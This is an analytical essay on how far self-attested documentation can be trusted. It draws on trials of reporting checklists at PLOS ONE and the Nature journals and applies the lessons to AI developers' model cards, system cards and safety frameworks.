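# Can Self-Attested Safety Documentation Be Trusted? Lessons from Reporting Checklists in Medicine and Biology

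## Self-attested documents and what it takes for one to be informative

A self-attestation is a party's statement that it has met a requirement. A biologist makes one by writing "page 4" next to the word "randomisation" on a journal's submission form, and an AI company makes one by publishing an account of the safety tests it ran on its own model. Readers of either document did not observe the work, so they have to decide how much to trust the statement. In the 1990s, medical journals began to adopt standard lists of what authors must report, and researchers have since tested, sometimes in randomised trials, whether asking authors to attest to each item improves anything. AI developers adopted comparable documents much later.

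Should readers believe such documents? Not on the strength of the attestation alone. A statement is evidence for its own truth only to the extent that its author would have been less likely to make it if it were false. If authors tick a box almost regardless of the facts, the tick is nearly worthless, even if nobody is lying. What can change this is verification, in which somebody compares the statement with evidence that its author does not control, together with some cost to the author when the two don't match. (An audit is verification by an outside party with agreed access, scope and rights to report.)

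### Reporting guidelines and checklists

A drug trial can go wrong in ways that its results do not reveal. Readers depend on the authors to report whether patients were assigned to treatments by chance and how many dropped out, and authors often leave this out. *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines* (Moher, Schulz and colleagues, 2010) cites an assessment of 80 trials and reviews that a journal for primary care doctors had summarised. In that assessment, 41 of the original articles described the treatment inadequately, so a doctor who believed the result would still have struggled to apply it.

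Journals adopted reporting guidelines as the remedy. Each is an agreed list of what a research paper of a given type must tell its readers. The best known, CONSORT, covers randomised trials and dates from 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items and a diagram of how participants moved through the trial. It opens with the statistician Douglas Altman's line that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done". In a review covering 16,604 trials, papers in journals that endorse CONSORT reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than papers in other journals, though Hopewell and colleagues concede that nobody can show endorsement caused the difference.

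Many journals only recommend a guideline. Several also require authors to submit a completed reporting checklist, a form that shows where in the manuscript each item appears (Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*). The checklist adds a second layer of attestation, since authors are now making claims about their paper as well as their study.

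### What the Landis items protect against

The main guideline for animal experiments is ARRIVE, first published in 2010. More than a thousand journals have endorsed it, but the results have been disappointing. *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0* (Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 30–40% of sampled publications gave details on randomisation, about 20% gave details on blinding, and fewer than 10% justified the sample size.

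A shorter list came out of a workshop that the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke held in June 2012. *A call for transparent reporting* (Landis, Amara and colleagues, 2012) asked authors to report at least four things, now usually known as the Landis items: randomisation, blinding, sample size calculation, and data handling, in particular excluded animals or data. Each item guards against a different way of getting a false result.

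Randomisation guards against differences between groups that existed before treatment. If a technician fills the treatment group first, it may end up with the animals that were easiest to catch, or with all the animals from one delivery, and any difference between those animals and the rest then looks like an effect of the drug. Blinding guards against people's expectations influencing the results. Those who allocate the animals, look after them or measure the outcome can all be blinded, and blinding matters most where measurement calls for judgement. *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials* (Hirst, Howick and colleagues, 2014) found that studies without randomisation tended to overestimate the benefit of treatment. It found no overall effect of blinding, but blinded studies did show smaller effects on behavioural scores, which an observer has to judge, though not on the volume of dead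 brain tissue, a more objective measure.

Calculating the sample size in advance guards against experiments too small to detect a real effect, whose positive results are also more likely to be false. Fixing the size beforehand, with a stopping rule, also prevents researchers from adding animals until the result becomes significant. Reporting exclusions guards against selective loss. Landis and colleagues give the example of a treatment that kills the weakest animals. If researchers leave the dead animals out of the paper, the survivors make the treatment look effective.

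Some evidence suggests that missing statements should worry a reader. Animal studies of the stroke drug NXY-059 whose authors gave information on randomisation, concealed allocation or blinded assessment found significantly smaller effects than the rest. But this is only a correlation between effect size and what authors reported, and Landis and colleagues accept that some poorly reported studies may have been well run.

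### The documents that AI developers write

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to machine learning. It proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish a one- or two-page record with it, and compared this record to TRIPOD, the reporting guideline for medical prediction models. A model card describes the model, its intended uses, its test results (ideally broken down by group) and its limits. In the paper's worked example, a smile detector, the card showed that the model's smile detections were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The developer writes the card for readers ranging from engineers and companies choosing a model to policymakers and the people the model affects. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that the card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and saw it as one tool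 alongside others such as third-party audits.

A system card is a longer report. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), defines it as covering a whole AI system, often several models working together. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models now mostly use the term for the report they publish with a new model on its safety tests and safeguards. Outside researchers, journalists, business customers and regulators read these reports. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the state's law on the most capable ("frontier") models, lets a developer use a system card or model card to meet its duty to publish certain facts about each new model.

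A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The planned response includes automated filters, access controls and protection of the model's weights against theft. Staff and boards read these frameworks as instructions, and outsiders read them as promises. Large developers in California must publish one and comply with it.

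A risk report is a developer's own assessment, with reasons, of how much danger its models pose at a given date. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, whereas system cards come out with each model. Anthropic's own experts draft the report. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and ordinarily decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board then receives it. Anthropic publishes a redacted version and discloses where it has made redactions.

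Developers have much more freedom over the contents of these documents than researchers reporting a trial have over a CONSORT checklist. Meta's card for LLaMA broke the training data down by source, but for LLaMA 2 the company said little more than that it had used a new mix of publicly available data. NTIA complained that such differences make it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". On a standard form, readers can at least see which items were left blank. California reduces the problem somewhat by listing required contents, but it requires only summaries of the risk assessments and their results.

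### Four separate questions

People often ask whether a document of this kind is "good", or whether its author "complied". That runs together four questions:

1. Does the document report the item? The share of required items that it reports, as independent readers judge it, is its completeness.
2. Does the author's answer on the checklist match the document? This is checklist accuracy.
3. Does the document match what its authors did or found? This is the truthfulness of the document.
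4. Was the work itself good enough?

Anyone with the paper and the checklist can assess completeness and checklist accuracy. Truthfulness is much harder to establish because it requires laboratory notebooks, raw data, or a record made before the results came in. Judging whether the work was good enough takes expertise, and an expert who has only the document can judge only the work it describes.

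Authors can fill in a reporting checklist completely and accurately for a weak study, such as one without randomisation. If the paper contains the sentence "animals were not randomised" and the checklist gives the right page for it, the checklist is accurate, and the sentence is presumably true. The reporting is also complete, because ARRIVE asks authors to state whether they used randomisation. Cramond, Irvine and colleagues (2016), in *Protocol for a retrospective, controlled cohort study*, adopted the same rule for scoring papers in the Nature journals, so authors meet a Landis item if they report the measure either as performed or as not performed. Such explicit statements that a measure was not performed are rare. *Preclinical pancreatic cancer mouse models for treatment with small molecule inhibitors* reviewed 297 articles, of which 102 gave no information on randomisation and one stated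 outright that there had been none.

Now suppose the authors had written "animals were randomised" when the technician had in fact put the first ten mice out of the cage into the treatment group. Completeness and checklist accuracy would be unchanged, and a reader who compared the form with the paper would find nothing wrong. Yet the document would be false, and it would look better than the honest one even though the study was just as weak.

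Researchers do confuse these questions. Logullo and colleagues, who work at the UK centre of a network that promotes reporting guidelines, object that others have used adherence to a checklist to measure a study's quality, although the developers never designed the guidelines for that purpose.

An AI developer's system card has the same gaps. Suppose a company reports that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons and found the risk low. An outsider can confirm that the card includes this statement. Checking whether the results were as described requires the test logs, and even accurate logs don't show whether the test was hard enough to reveal the capability.

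### How far a tick should move a reader

The likelihood ratio measures how informative a statement is. It is the rate at which authors make the statement when it is true, divided by the rate at which they make it when it is false. A statement with a ratio of 1 carries no information. To update on a statement, the reader multiplies the prior odds that it is true by the ratio.

Suppose half of the papers submitted to a journal report a certain item, and authors tick the box for it in 98% of the papers that report it and 90% of the papers that don't. The false ticks come from authors who are in a hurry or who remember writing a sentence that a co-author later cut. Out of 1,000 papers, 490 would have a true tick and 450 a false one. Seeing a tick should therefore raise a reader's estimate of the chance that a paper reports the item from 50% to about 52% (490 out of 940).

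Then the journal has somebody compare the forms with the manuscripts, and the rate of false ticks falls from 90% to 20%. There are still 490 true ticks but only 100 false ones, so a reader who sees a tick can now be about 83% confident that it is true.

| Invented example | No checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| Box ticked, item truly reported | 98% | 98% |
| Box ticked, item not reported | 90% | 20% |
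| Likelihood ratio of a tick | 1.09 | 4.9 |
| Chance that the paper reports the item, given a tick | 52% | 83% |
| The same, given an empty box | 17% | 2% |

Authors whose papers report the item behave the same way in both columns. The whole gain comes from authors whose papers don't report it, so a high rate of ticks among compliant authors doesn't show that a tick is informative. An empty box is fairly informative even without checking, because few people deny doing something they did, but only 60 of the 1,000 papers have one.

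The probability that a ticked item is actually reported also depends on how many papers report it overall. If only 10% do, roughly the upper limit that Percie du Sert and colleagues give for sample size justifications, even a tick from the checked journal raises that probability to just 35%.

All of this concerns the accuracy of checklists, which a reader can check just by reading the paper carefully. The same arithmetic applies to truthfulness, but checking that requires evidence from inside the laboratory or company.

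### Why rely on self-attestation at all

Authors know more about their own work than anyone who checks it. Readers of a mouse study did not see how the technician chose the mice, and nobody outside an AI company can list every test it ran on an unreleased model. Checkers therefore have to start from what the author discloses, if only to know where to look. But knowing more also makes it easy for an author to mislead them.

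Self-attestation also takes journals little effort, whereas reviewers are volunteers and, as Landis and colleagues note, often overextended. Authors do supply statements that journals insist on. Most animal studies describe compliance with animal regulations, which journals require, but few report on randomisation or blinding. However, Percie du Sert and colleagues report that in a randomised trial at the journal *PLOS ONE*, requesting a checklist without verifying it failed to improve what authors disclosed.

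Filling in a checklist can also prompt reflection. Someone who must explain how they allocated animals may notice that they have no good answer. Mitchell and colleagues make this argument for model cards, using the example of a toxic-comment classifier whose first version performed badly on terms such as "gay" and "lesbian". Some of its users discovered the fault. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the developers might have found it earlier if a card with results broken down by term had been a routine part of release. The argument is plausible, but it depends on timing. A checklist that authors first see at submission comes too late to change the experiment, which is why Percie du Sert and colleagues want funders and ethics committees to ask for the same information at the planning stage.

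Finally, an attestation gives others a statement they can hold its author to, which they would lack if the company published nothing about its safety tests. In California, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large frontier developer may not make such a statement about its compliance with its own framework. The prohibition does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Enforcement also requires someone to discover that a statement was false, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

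## PLOS ONE: a required checklist that nobody checked

When researchers began a trial at the open-access journal *PLOS ONE* in 2015, it was publishing about 32,000 research articles a year, some 5,000 of which described experiments on live animals. The journal encouraged authors to follow ARRIVE, a 20-item reporting guideline from Britain's National Centre for the Replacement, Refinement and Reduction of Animals in Research (NC3Rs), but did not require a checklist.

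This kind of encouragement seems to achieve little. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* (Leung, Rousseau-Blass and colleagues, 2018) compared papers from journals that supported ARRIVE with papers from journals that did not. Reporting improved slightly between 2009 and 2015, by a similar amount in both groups.

A stronger policy is to make authors fill in the checklist. Malcolm Macleod and Emily Sena, who study the quality of animal research at the University of Edinburgh, led a trial of this policy, IICARus (Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines), with the journal's staff. It is a fairly pure test of self-attestation because the journal asked for the form and then did nothing with it.

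### How the trial worked

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in which journal staff randomly assigned 1,689 submitted manuscripts to two groups between March and June 2015, balancing them by the corresponding author's country. The 844 manuscripts in the control group went through the usual process. For each of the other 845, the journal sent an email saying that the manuscript could not advance until its authors had completed an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page on which they had addressed each item.

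PLOS ONE mostly didn't enforce this requirement. Staff sent one reminder to authors who didn't return the checklist, then let the manuscript through anyway. Nobody ever compared a completed checklist with its manuscript.

Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial. Staff were to tell any author who asked about the extra form that some members of the editorial team pursued improvements more intensively than others, but no author asked.

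The researchers then scored the papers the journal had accepted, 340 from the control group and 332 from the checklist group. (The abstract gives the total as 762, a misprint for 672.) They divided ARRIVE's 20 items into 38 subitems, and those into 108 questions. Two people scored each paper without knowing its group or each other's answers, and a third settled their disagreements. To qualify as scorers, outside volunteers had to answer every question about the Landis items correctly on three papers in a row.

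All this scoring measured completeness. Nobody scored the checklists' accuracy, so we don't know how many of the page numbers authors gave led to the right information.

### What changed

The main question was whether more papers in the checklist group would report all 38 subitems. No paper in either group did. The median paper reported about 14 subitems in the control group and about 15 in the checklist group.

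| | Usual handling | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reporting all 38 subitems | 0 | 0 |
| Median share of relevant subitems reported | 36.8% | 39.5% |
| Animal husbandry | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Randomisation | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Blinded assessment of outcomes | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| Sample size calculation | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Excluded animals | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| All four Landis items | 1.5% | 0.9% |
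| Median days in the editorial office | 6 | 9 |

Of the 38 subitems, only the reporting of husbandry improved by a statistically significant amount. Husbandry covers the animals' daily conditions, such as light cycle, temperature and access to food and water. Five control papers and three checklist papers reported all four Landis items.

The result changed little when Hair and colleagues excluded the 31 of 332 papers in the checklist group that had no completed checklist, so authors who ignored the email do not explain it. A reader who knew that a team had returned its checklist could therefore have expected the paper to report roughly one more subitem than it otherwise would have.

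### Why authors could return the form and still leave most items out

Teams had to state on the form where each item was in the manuscript, which they could do without changing the manuscript. Clark and Alvino (2018), writing from the journal's side in *Building research evidence towards reproducibility of animal research*, point out that the request came at submission, whereas authors expect to amend their manuscript during revision. They also suspect that the list was too long and that the journal should have asked more than once.

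Some authors probably believed they had reported an item when they had reported only part of it. For example, a team that stated how many mice it used can write a page number next to "sample size" without having explained how it chose that many. *Preclinical pancreatic cancer mouse models for treatment with small molecule inhibitors* reviewed 297 mouse studies, and 82% of them gave the number of animals but not the method for deciding on it.

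Other authors leave items out deliberately. When the NC3Rs surveyed researchers who work with live animals, the main reason they gave for omitting an ARRIVE item was that they thought it unnecessary to disclose (Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues, 2018, *Revision of the ARRIVE guidelines*). Researchers also often misunderstood measures against bias or considered them irrelevant to their own work, and having to enter page numbers on a form does nothing to change these views.

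A little direct evidence of inaccurate forms comes from elsewhere. Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, looked at 250 papers from 2018 with at least one author at a Danish university. Eighteen claimed to comply with ARRIVE, but none came close to doing so. Three of the 18 included a checklist, and the reviewers found inconsistencies between the forms and the papers. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of thigmotactic behaviour*, which covers rodent studies of pain, also found only three papers with checklists, one of which still left out the sample size calculation and the excluded animals. With so few forms, these cases show that inaccurate answers occur but not how often.

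### Why husbandry might have moved when blinding did not

The trial data cannot settle this, so the rest of this paragraph is interpretation. The most likely explanation is that an honest answer about husbandry takes almost no effort and carries almost no risk for the paper. Staff at every animal facility know its light cycle and room temperature, so an author who sees the item on the form can ask a colleague and add a sentence the same afternoon. No peer reviewer will think less of the paper for it.

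Blinding is different because if the person who measured the outcomes knew which animals had received the drug, authors can't fix that at submission. They can honestly add only a sentence admitting it, which gives reviewers a reason to reject the paper. They can also say nothing, and in this trial they had no reason to expect that anyone would notice.

Figures from Denmark fit this account. Between 2009 and 2018, the share of animal studies that reported on conflicts of interest rose from 37.6% to 90.4%, while the share that reported blinded outcome assessment rose only from 23.6% to 38.0%. Aarhus University's *Still room for improvement when researchers publish the results of animal experiments* attributes the larger rise to journals making conflict-of-interest statements an absolute requirement. Such statements are also easy to supply after the work is finished.

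Two of the trial's own results fit less well. Reporting of animal housing stayed below 3% in both groups, though facilities presumably know as much about housing as about husbandry. The scoring may partly explain this, since Hair and colleagues say it was often hard to decide how many of the details mentioned in ARRIVE a paper needed to give. Reporting of randomisation seems to have risen by 12 percentage points, even though authors can't add randomisation after an experiment any more than they can add blinding.

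Perhaps "random" is easier to use loosely than "blinded", which has no similar everyday meaning. A scientist whose technician took mice out of the cage in no particular order may sincerely write that the animals were "randomly assigned". Few authors describe the procedure well enough for a reader to tell whether it was truly random. In the pancreatic cancer review, 195 articles mentioned randomisation but only 11 fully described how the researchers had done it. Some of the apparent gain at *PLOS ONE* could therefore come from true statements that authors would otherwise have forgotten to include, and some from false ones. The scorers had only the papers, so they could not have distinguished the two.

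### How much weight the result can bear

Full compliance was a very strict test. Before the trial, the journal's editors estimated that almost no papers met it, and the researchers planned for a rise from 1% to 10%. When both groups score zero, the main outcome can't show whether the checklist was useless or added several items to every paper. The secondary results matter more, and the median is the most informative, because a large general improvement would have raised it.

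Smaller gains could be real. The researchers designed the comparison of individual subitems to detect a jump from 30% to 50%, and they corrected for making 38 comparisons, which makes it harder for any one of them to reach significance. Reporting of sample size calculations doubled from a very low base. Without that correction, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 0.5 to 7.5 percentage points, but with 38 comparisons a result like this can easily arise by chance.

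The evidence of improvement is stronger for randomisation. ARRIVE's 2010 version put randomisation and blinding in the same subitem, and reporting on that combined measure rose only from 8.3% to 10.5%. Hair and colleagues found a gain in reporting of randomisation when they separated the two, in an analysis they had not planned in advance and did not test for significance. A simple calculation from their counts gives an interval of about 5 to 20 percentage points for that gain. For blinding, the interval runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 6, so a large improvement is unlikely. The researchers' summary, "little or no impact", is fair for the checklist as a whole but may understate the gain for randomisation.

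The scorers disagreed a good deal on some questions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement, they scored 0.90 on whether the title named the species, but slightly below 0 on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis (such as a single animal or a whole cage) for at least one statistical test. Such disagreement can hide real differences, but it is a weaker explanation for the flat result on blinding. *Impact of an Intervention to Improve Compliance With the ARRIVE Guidelines*, a 2017 interim report by Sena, put agreement on six questions about measures against bias at 73–91%.

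The trial's biggest limit is that it had no third group in which someone checked the completed checklists. Hair and colleagues think editorial checks may be what was missing, and reporting did improve more at the Nature journals, where editors were heavily involved. But the Nature journals also used a different checklist and asked for it at revision, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking. A later trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open* tested expert checking directly. Clark and Alvino offer weaker evidence from *PLOS ONE* itself, which does consistently check the checklists for clinical trials and systematic reviews. In their experience, authors comply better where the journal sets clear requirements and checks that they are met.

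### What the unchecked form cost

The request slowed papers down. The median time in the editorial office rose by three days, and the median time from submission until an academic editor was assigned rose from 9 days to 13. Later stages took no longer. These figures include the time authors spent on the form, so they measure delay rather than staff hours. But someone still had to send the emails and chase the missing forms, and the journal gained very little from that work.

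Checking would have taken far more work. *PLOS ONE* received around 44,000 submissions a year, and scoring one animal study against all of ARRIVE meant answering about a hundred questions. Editors at many journals already struggle to enforce their existing rules. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* (2023) attributes this mainly to overwork, and cites an associate editor at a physiology journal who confirmed that editors don't have to read the papers they handle in full.

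### The 2020 revision of ARRIVE

The NC3Rs revised the guidelines partly because of the *PLOS ONE* result. Macleod, Sena and Clark sat on the working group. Outside experts from 19 countries ranked the items by how important each is for judging whether a finding is reliable, and the group used the ranking to split the list in two. The "Essential 10" are the minimum that every paper should report. The other 11 items form a "Recommended Set", which journals can turn to later.

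The Essential 10 now includes all four Landis items and lists randomisation and blinding separately. Husbandry, the only item that clearly improved when nobody checked the form, is in the Recommended Set.

The new wording also leaves less room for vague answers. Under the version that Percie du Sert and colleagues published in 2020, authors must say who knew the group allocation at each stage of the experiment, so the word "blinded" is no longer enough. Authors who excluded no animals must say so. The answer column on the new checklist is for a line number "or reason for not reporting", so authors who left something out can still complete the form honestly.

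The list was shortened to make checking practical. NC3Rs' *ARRIVE Implementation Action Plan* asks journals to have editors or staff assess every animal study against the Essential 10, ideally after peer review, and to publish only if authors supply whatever is missing. But two of the journals covered by *Reporting preclinical gene therapy studies* (2025) only ask authors to state or confirm that their experiments comply with ARRIVE.

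Recent surveys still find the same gaps in reporting. None of the 297 pancreatic cancer papers fully reported its criteria for including and excluding animals, and only five met all the criteria for sample size. *Extracellular Vesicles Are Associated With Biological, Mechanical, and Structural Tendon Healing Metrics* (2026) covers a field whose papers all date from after 2018. Its reviewers judged the reporting of blinding and exclusions inadequate, and found no significant link between a paper's year of publication and its transparency. These surveys are a poor test of the revision, though, because they don't separate journals that check the Essential 10 from journals that only recommend it. There appears to be no randomised trial of the shorter list, with or without checking.

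## The Nature journals: a mandatory checklist during revision

In May 2013, two years before the *PLOS ONE* trial began, *Nature* and its sister journals started requiring a reporting checklist for life sciences papers, and their editors read the completed forms. Reporting improved far more than it later did at *PLOS ONE*, but the journals introduced the checklist for all these papers at once, so there was no randomised control group and the cause of the improvement is harder to establish.

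### The policy

*Reducing our irreproducibility*, the Nature editorial that announced the change, conceded that journals compound the problem of unreliable research when they scrutinise results too little or publish too few details for others to assess them. Four of the new checklist's ten items were the Landis items, and the rest covered statistics and figures, reagents such as antibodies and cell lines, details of the animals, research on human subjects, data deposition and custom computer code. Authors had to say where in the manuscript they had addressed each item.

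Nature's *Reporting Life Sciences Research* (2013), its instructions for authors, required a statement about randomisation and another about blinding for every animal experiment, "even if simply to state that blinding was not possible". The journals asked for less in papers on in vitro experiments, which use cells or tissue outside a living animal. If such a paper did not mention blinding, readers were to assume there had been none.

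In the same month, the journals also dropped length limits on methods sections, began hiring statisticians as consultants on some papers, and encouraged authors to publish the data behind their graphs.

### What editors did with the forms

An editor at the journals' publisher described the procedure in the slides *Promoting Transparent Research Methods, Protocols and Data to Reduce Irreproducibility* (Hufton, 2015). Referees could see the completed form, and editors made sure that the manuscript contained all the relevant information before formally accepting it. The journals did not publish the form. Three of the publisher's employees gave a similar account in Science Editor's *Three Approaches to Support Reproducible Research* (2019). They called monitoring compliance resource-intensive and sometimes frustrating, but "absolutely necessary" to get any benefit from the checklist. Both accounts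 are the publisher's own testimony, and neither reports how often an editor delayed a paper over a missing statement.

Nature Communications was laxer than other journals in the family. Until September 2018, its editors generally did not show the life sciences form to reviewers and treated it mainly as guidance for authors, according to the journal's *Reproducibility* (2018).

Sources differ on when authors had to fill in the form, probably because practice varied. Nature Methods' *Reporting standards to enhance article reproducibility* announced that from May 2013 authors would complete it when a manuscript went back to reviewers, but noted that *Nature Neuroscience* already required a methods checklist before the first round of review. In 2015, Hufton described a form that authors completed before review and updated when they resubmitted. In either case, authors had the form before acceptance,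 while they could still revise the paper.

### The before-and-after study

Macleod and Sena, who also led the *PLOS ONE* trial, helped run the main evaluation, *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019), usually known as NPQIP. It covered 448 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, about half of them submitted before May 2013 and half after. A researcher matched each one with a paper on a similar topic that another publisher had published at around the same time. The 448 comparison papers came from 198 journals, with more from *PLOS ONE* than from any other.

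The researcher blacked out dates, authors' names and references so that the scorers would not know which papers came before the policy. As in the *PLOS ONE* trial, two people scored each paper. They used 74 questions drawn from the ten items. After the team removed duplicates and ineligible papers, 879 remained.

In the Nature journals, none of 203 animal studies reported every relevant Landis item before the checklist was introduced, compared with 31 of 189 (16.4%) afterward. In the comparison journals, 1 of 164 did so before and 1 of 189 after.

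| Animal studies in the Nature journals | Addressed at all, before | Addressed at all, after | Reported as done, before | Reported as done, after | Other journals, addressed at all, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 10% | 68% | 2%* | 11%* | 12% |
| Blinding | 6% | 63% | 4% | 23% | 5% |
| Sample size calculation | 4% | 64% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Exclusions | 14% | 31% | – | – | 12% |

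*Papers that described the method of randomisation.

Poor reporting of exclusions held the combined figure down. A paper counted only if it reported every relevant item, so the figure would have stayed near 31% even if all the other items had reached 100%. The wording of the instructions may partly explain the poor reporting. Authors had to explain any difference between the number of animals at the start and end of an analysis, but the instructions did not explicitly require them to report that they had excluded none.

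Reporting of in vitro work improved much less. Only 6 of 182 papers reported all the relevant items after the change, compared with none of 159 before it. About 18% addressed randomisation and 23% addressed blinding.

Results on the rest of the checklist were mixed. The share of animal studies that gave exact sample sizes rose from 46% to 69%. Among papers using cell lines, the share that reported a recent test for mycoplasma, a common bacterial contaminant, rose from 1% to 26%. Code sharing did not improve, though few papers had any code to share.

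The publisher employed the person who selected the Nature papers, and one of its staff sat on the committee that managed the study, though Cramond and colleagues gave control of the data and the analysis to a separate committee of academics. The researchers also changed their definition of success before looking at any data. The original test, which the journals' own editors had asked for, was whether 80% of animal studies would report all the Landis items. The team replaced this with whether that share had changed. Replacing it seems reasonable, since 80% overall would require about 94% on each item if the items were independent, but the journals missed the original target by a wide margin.

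The figures also give reason to doubt the publisher's account of its procedure. More than a third of the animal studies that editors accepted under the new policy contained no adequate statement about blinding, although the journals required one for every animal experiment. Strict scoring explains some of this, because a paper with several animal experiments had to cover all of them. But the assessors never saw the completed forms, so nobody knows whether authors left answers blank and editors accepted the forms anyway, or whether authors and editors both thought that the paper complied. The study therefore measures the completeness of reporting in the papers but not the accuracy of the checklists.

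### "Not blinded" counts as compliance

Authors could meet the blinding requirement by admitting that they had not blinded the assessment. After the policy, 42 animal studies in the Nature journals reported blinding and another 73 only mentioned it, usually to admit that there had been none. The share of studies meeting the requirement rose from 6% to 63%, mainly because more authors disclosed a lack of blinding.

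Such a disclosure is still useful. An author gains little by falsely reporting that an experiment was unblinded, so a reader can believe the report and give the result less weight. Before 2013, the same reader would have found no statement about blinding and had to guess.

The rise from 4% to 23% in the share of papers that reported blinding is harder to interpret. It could mean that more scientists blinded their experiments, that more of those who already did so mentioned it, or that some claimed it loosely because they had to fill in a form. An increase in actual blinding probably explains little of the rise. The papers in the "after" group were submitted between May 2013 and November 2014, and many of their experiments must have been finished or well under way before the scientists saw the checklist. Scientists can add experiments during revision, but they rarely run a whole new study.

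The journals' own authors also doubted that practice had changed much. *Towards minimum reporting standards for life sciences* (Swaminathan and Macleod, 2019) presented a 2017 survey in which 83% of authors thought the checklist had significantly improved the reporting of statistics in the journals' papers. Only 27% named the adoption of practices to reduce bias as an area of improvement.

### *Nature* against *Cell*, and a computer's reading

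Many of NPQIP's comparison papers came from far less selective journals. Han, Olonisakin and colleagues (2017), in *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, chose a more similar journal, *Cell*, which recommended that authors report much the same information but had no checklist for animal studies. They took the first 20 eligible papers on mammals that each journal published in 2013 and again in 2015.

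| Papers that addressed the item | *Nature* 2013 | *Nature* 2015 | *Cell* 2013 | *Cell* 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 15% | 85% | 5% | 0% |
| Blinding | 35% | 100% | 5% | 30% |
| Sample size | 5% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

Each group had only 20 papers, so one paper changes a result by five percentage points and the exact percentages are imprecise. But the gains at *Nature* are much too large to be chance, and they remain significant after correcting for testing 16 items. They are also larger than the gains in NPQIP, perhaps because Han and colleagues looked only at *Nature* itself and excluded studies of flies and worms.

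In about half of the compliant papers, the authors reported that they had not taken the relevant measure (47% for randomisation, 55% for blinding, 40% for sample size). Han and colleagues read this as "a substantial amount of truthful reporting". They are right about the admissions, but these can't show that other papers' claims of randomisation were true.

Menke, Roelandse and colleagues (2020), in *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric*, used software called SciScore to analyse a much larger sample. The software searched the methods sections of about 1.6 million open-access papers for sentences on topics such as blinding, randomisation and the sex of the animals, and for details that identify the reagents. It scored each paper out of 10, and a journal's Rigor and Transparency Index is its average score for a given year. *Nature*'s average rose by nearly two points in the few years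 around the introduction of the checklist. The average for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*), which had published calls for more rigour, rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because *Nature*'s score was already rising before the checklist. The figures for *PNAS* start two years after it, so the comparison doesn't cover the same period for both journals. The software also credits a sentence that merely addresses randomisation, and can't assess whether the authors did it properly. Still, the index and the two smaller studies all indicate a change at *Nature* in about 2013.

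### Why the Nature journals improved and *PLOS ONE* did not

Reporting of blinding rose by 57 percentage points at the Nature journals but barely changed at *PLOS ONE*, where nobody compared the forms with the manuscripts. The obvious difference is that Nature's editors read the forms and could reject papers, but the journals also differed in several other ways.

A general improvement across biology explains little of the change, because the comparison journals improved only slightly. Prestige can't explain it by itself either, because the Nature journals were just as prestigious before May 2013, and *Cell* improved little without a checklist. But prestige may have made the checklist work better. A team whose paper is close to acceptance at *Nature* will do a lot of paperwork, and nobody has shown that authors at a less selective journal would do the same.

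The length of the form is harder to rule out. Nature's list had ten items and ARRIVE had 20, and authors may answer a shorter list more carefully. In a talk reported in the National Academies' *Checklists and Guidelines* (2020), Shai Silberberg of the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke argued that authors overlook important items on long checklists. But the difference in length was smaller than the item counts suggest. Many of Nature's items had several parts, so NPQIP needed 74 questions to score them, compared with 108 for ARRIVE.

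The effect of timing is just as hard to separate from the effect of checking. *PLOS ONE* asked for its form at submission, when authors did not expect to change anything, while authors at the Nature journals had the form while revising their papers. Neither NPQIP nor Han and colleagues compared journals that asked at different stages. Some *Nature Neuroscience* papers in the "before" group may also have gone through the journal's earlier checklist, in which case NPQIP slightly understates the improvement.

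Other reforms introduced in the same month could also explain some of the improvement. More space for methods probably mattered little for the Landis items, because an author needs only one sentence to say that nobody was blinded. *Nature Methods* could be used to check this, because it had long had no limit on the length of its methods sections. If its reporting improved as much as that of the other journals, extra space was not the cause. NPQIP included 43 of its papers and made the data public, but did not report results for each journal. The statistical consultants may well have contributed to the better reporting of sample sizes and tests.

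Editors may also have changed which papers they published by rejecting those with poor answers on the form. NPQIP covered only published papers, so it can't rule this out. But many authors who admitted to unblinded experiments were still published, so editors can't have rejected papers for that reason very often.

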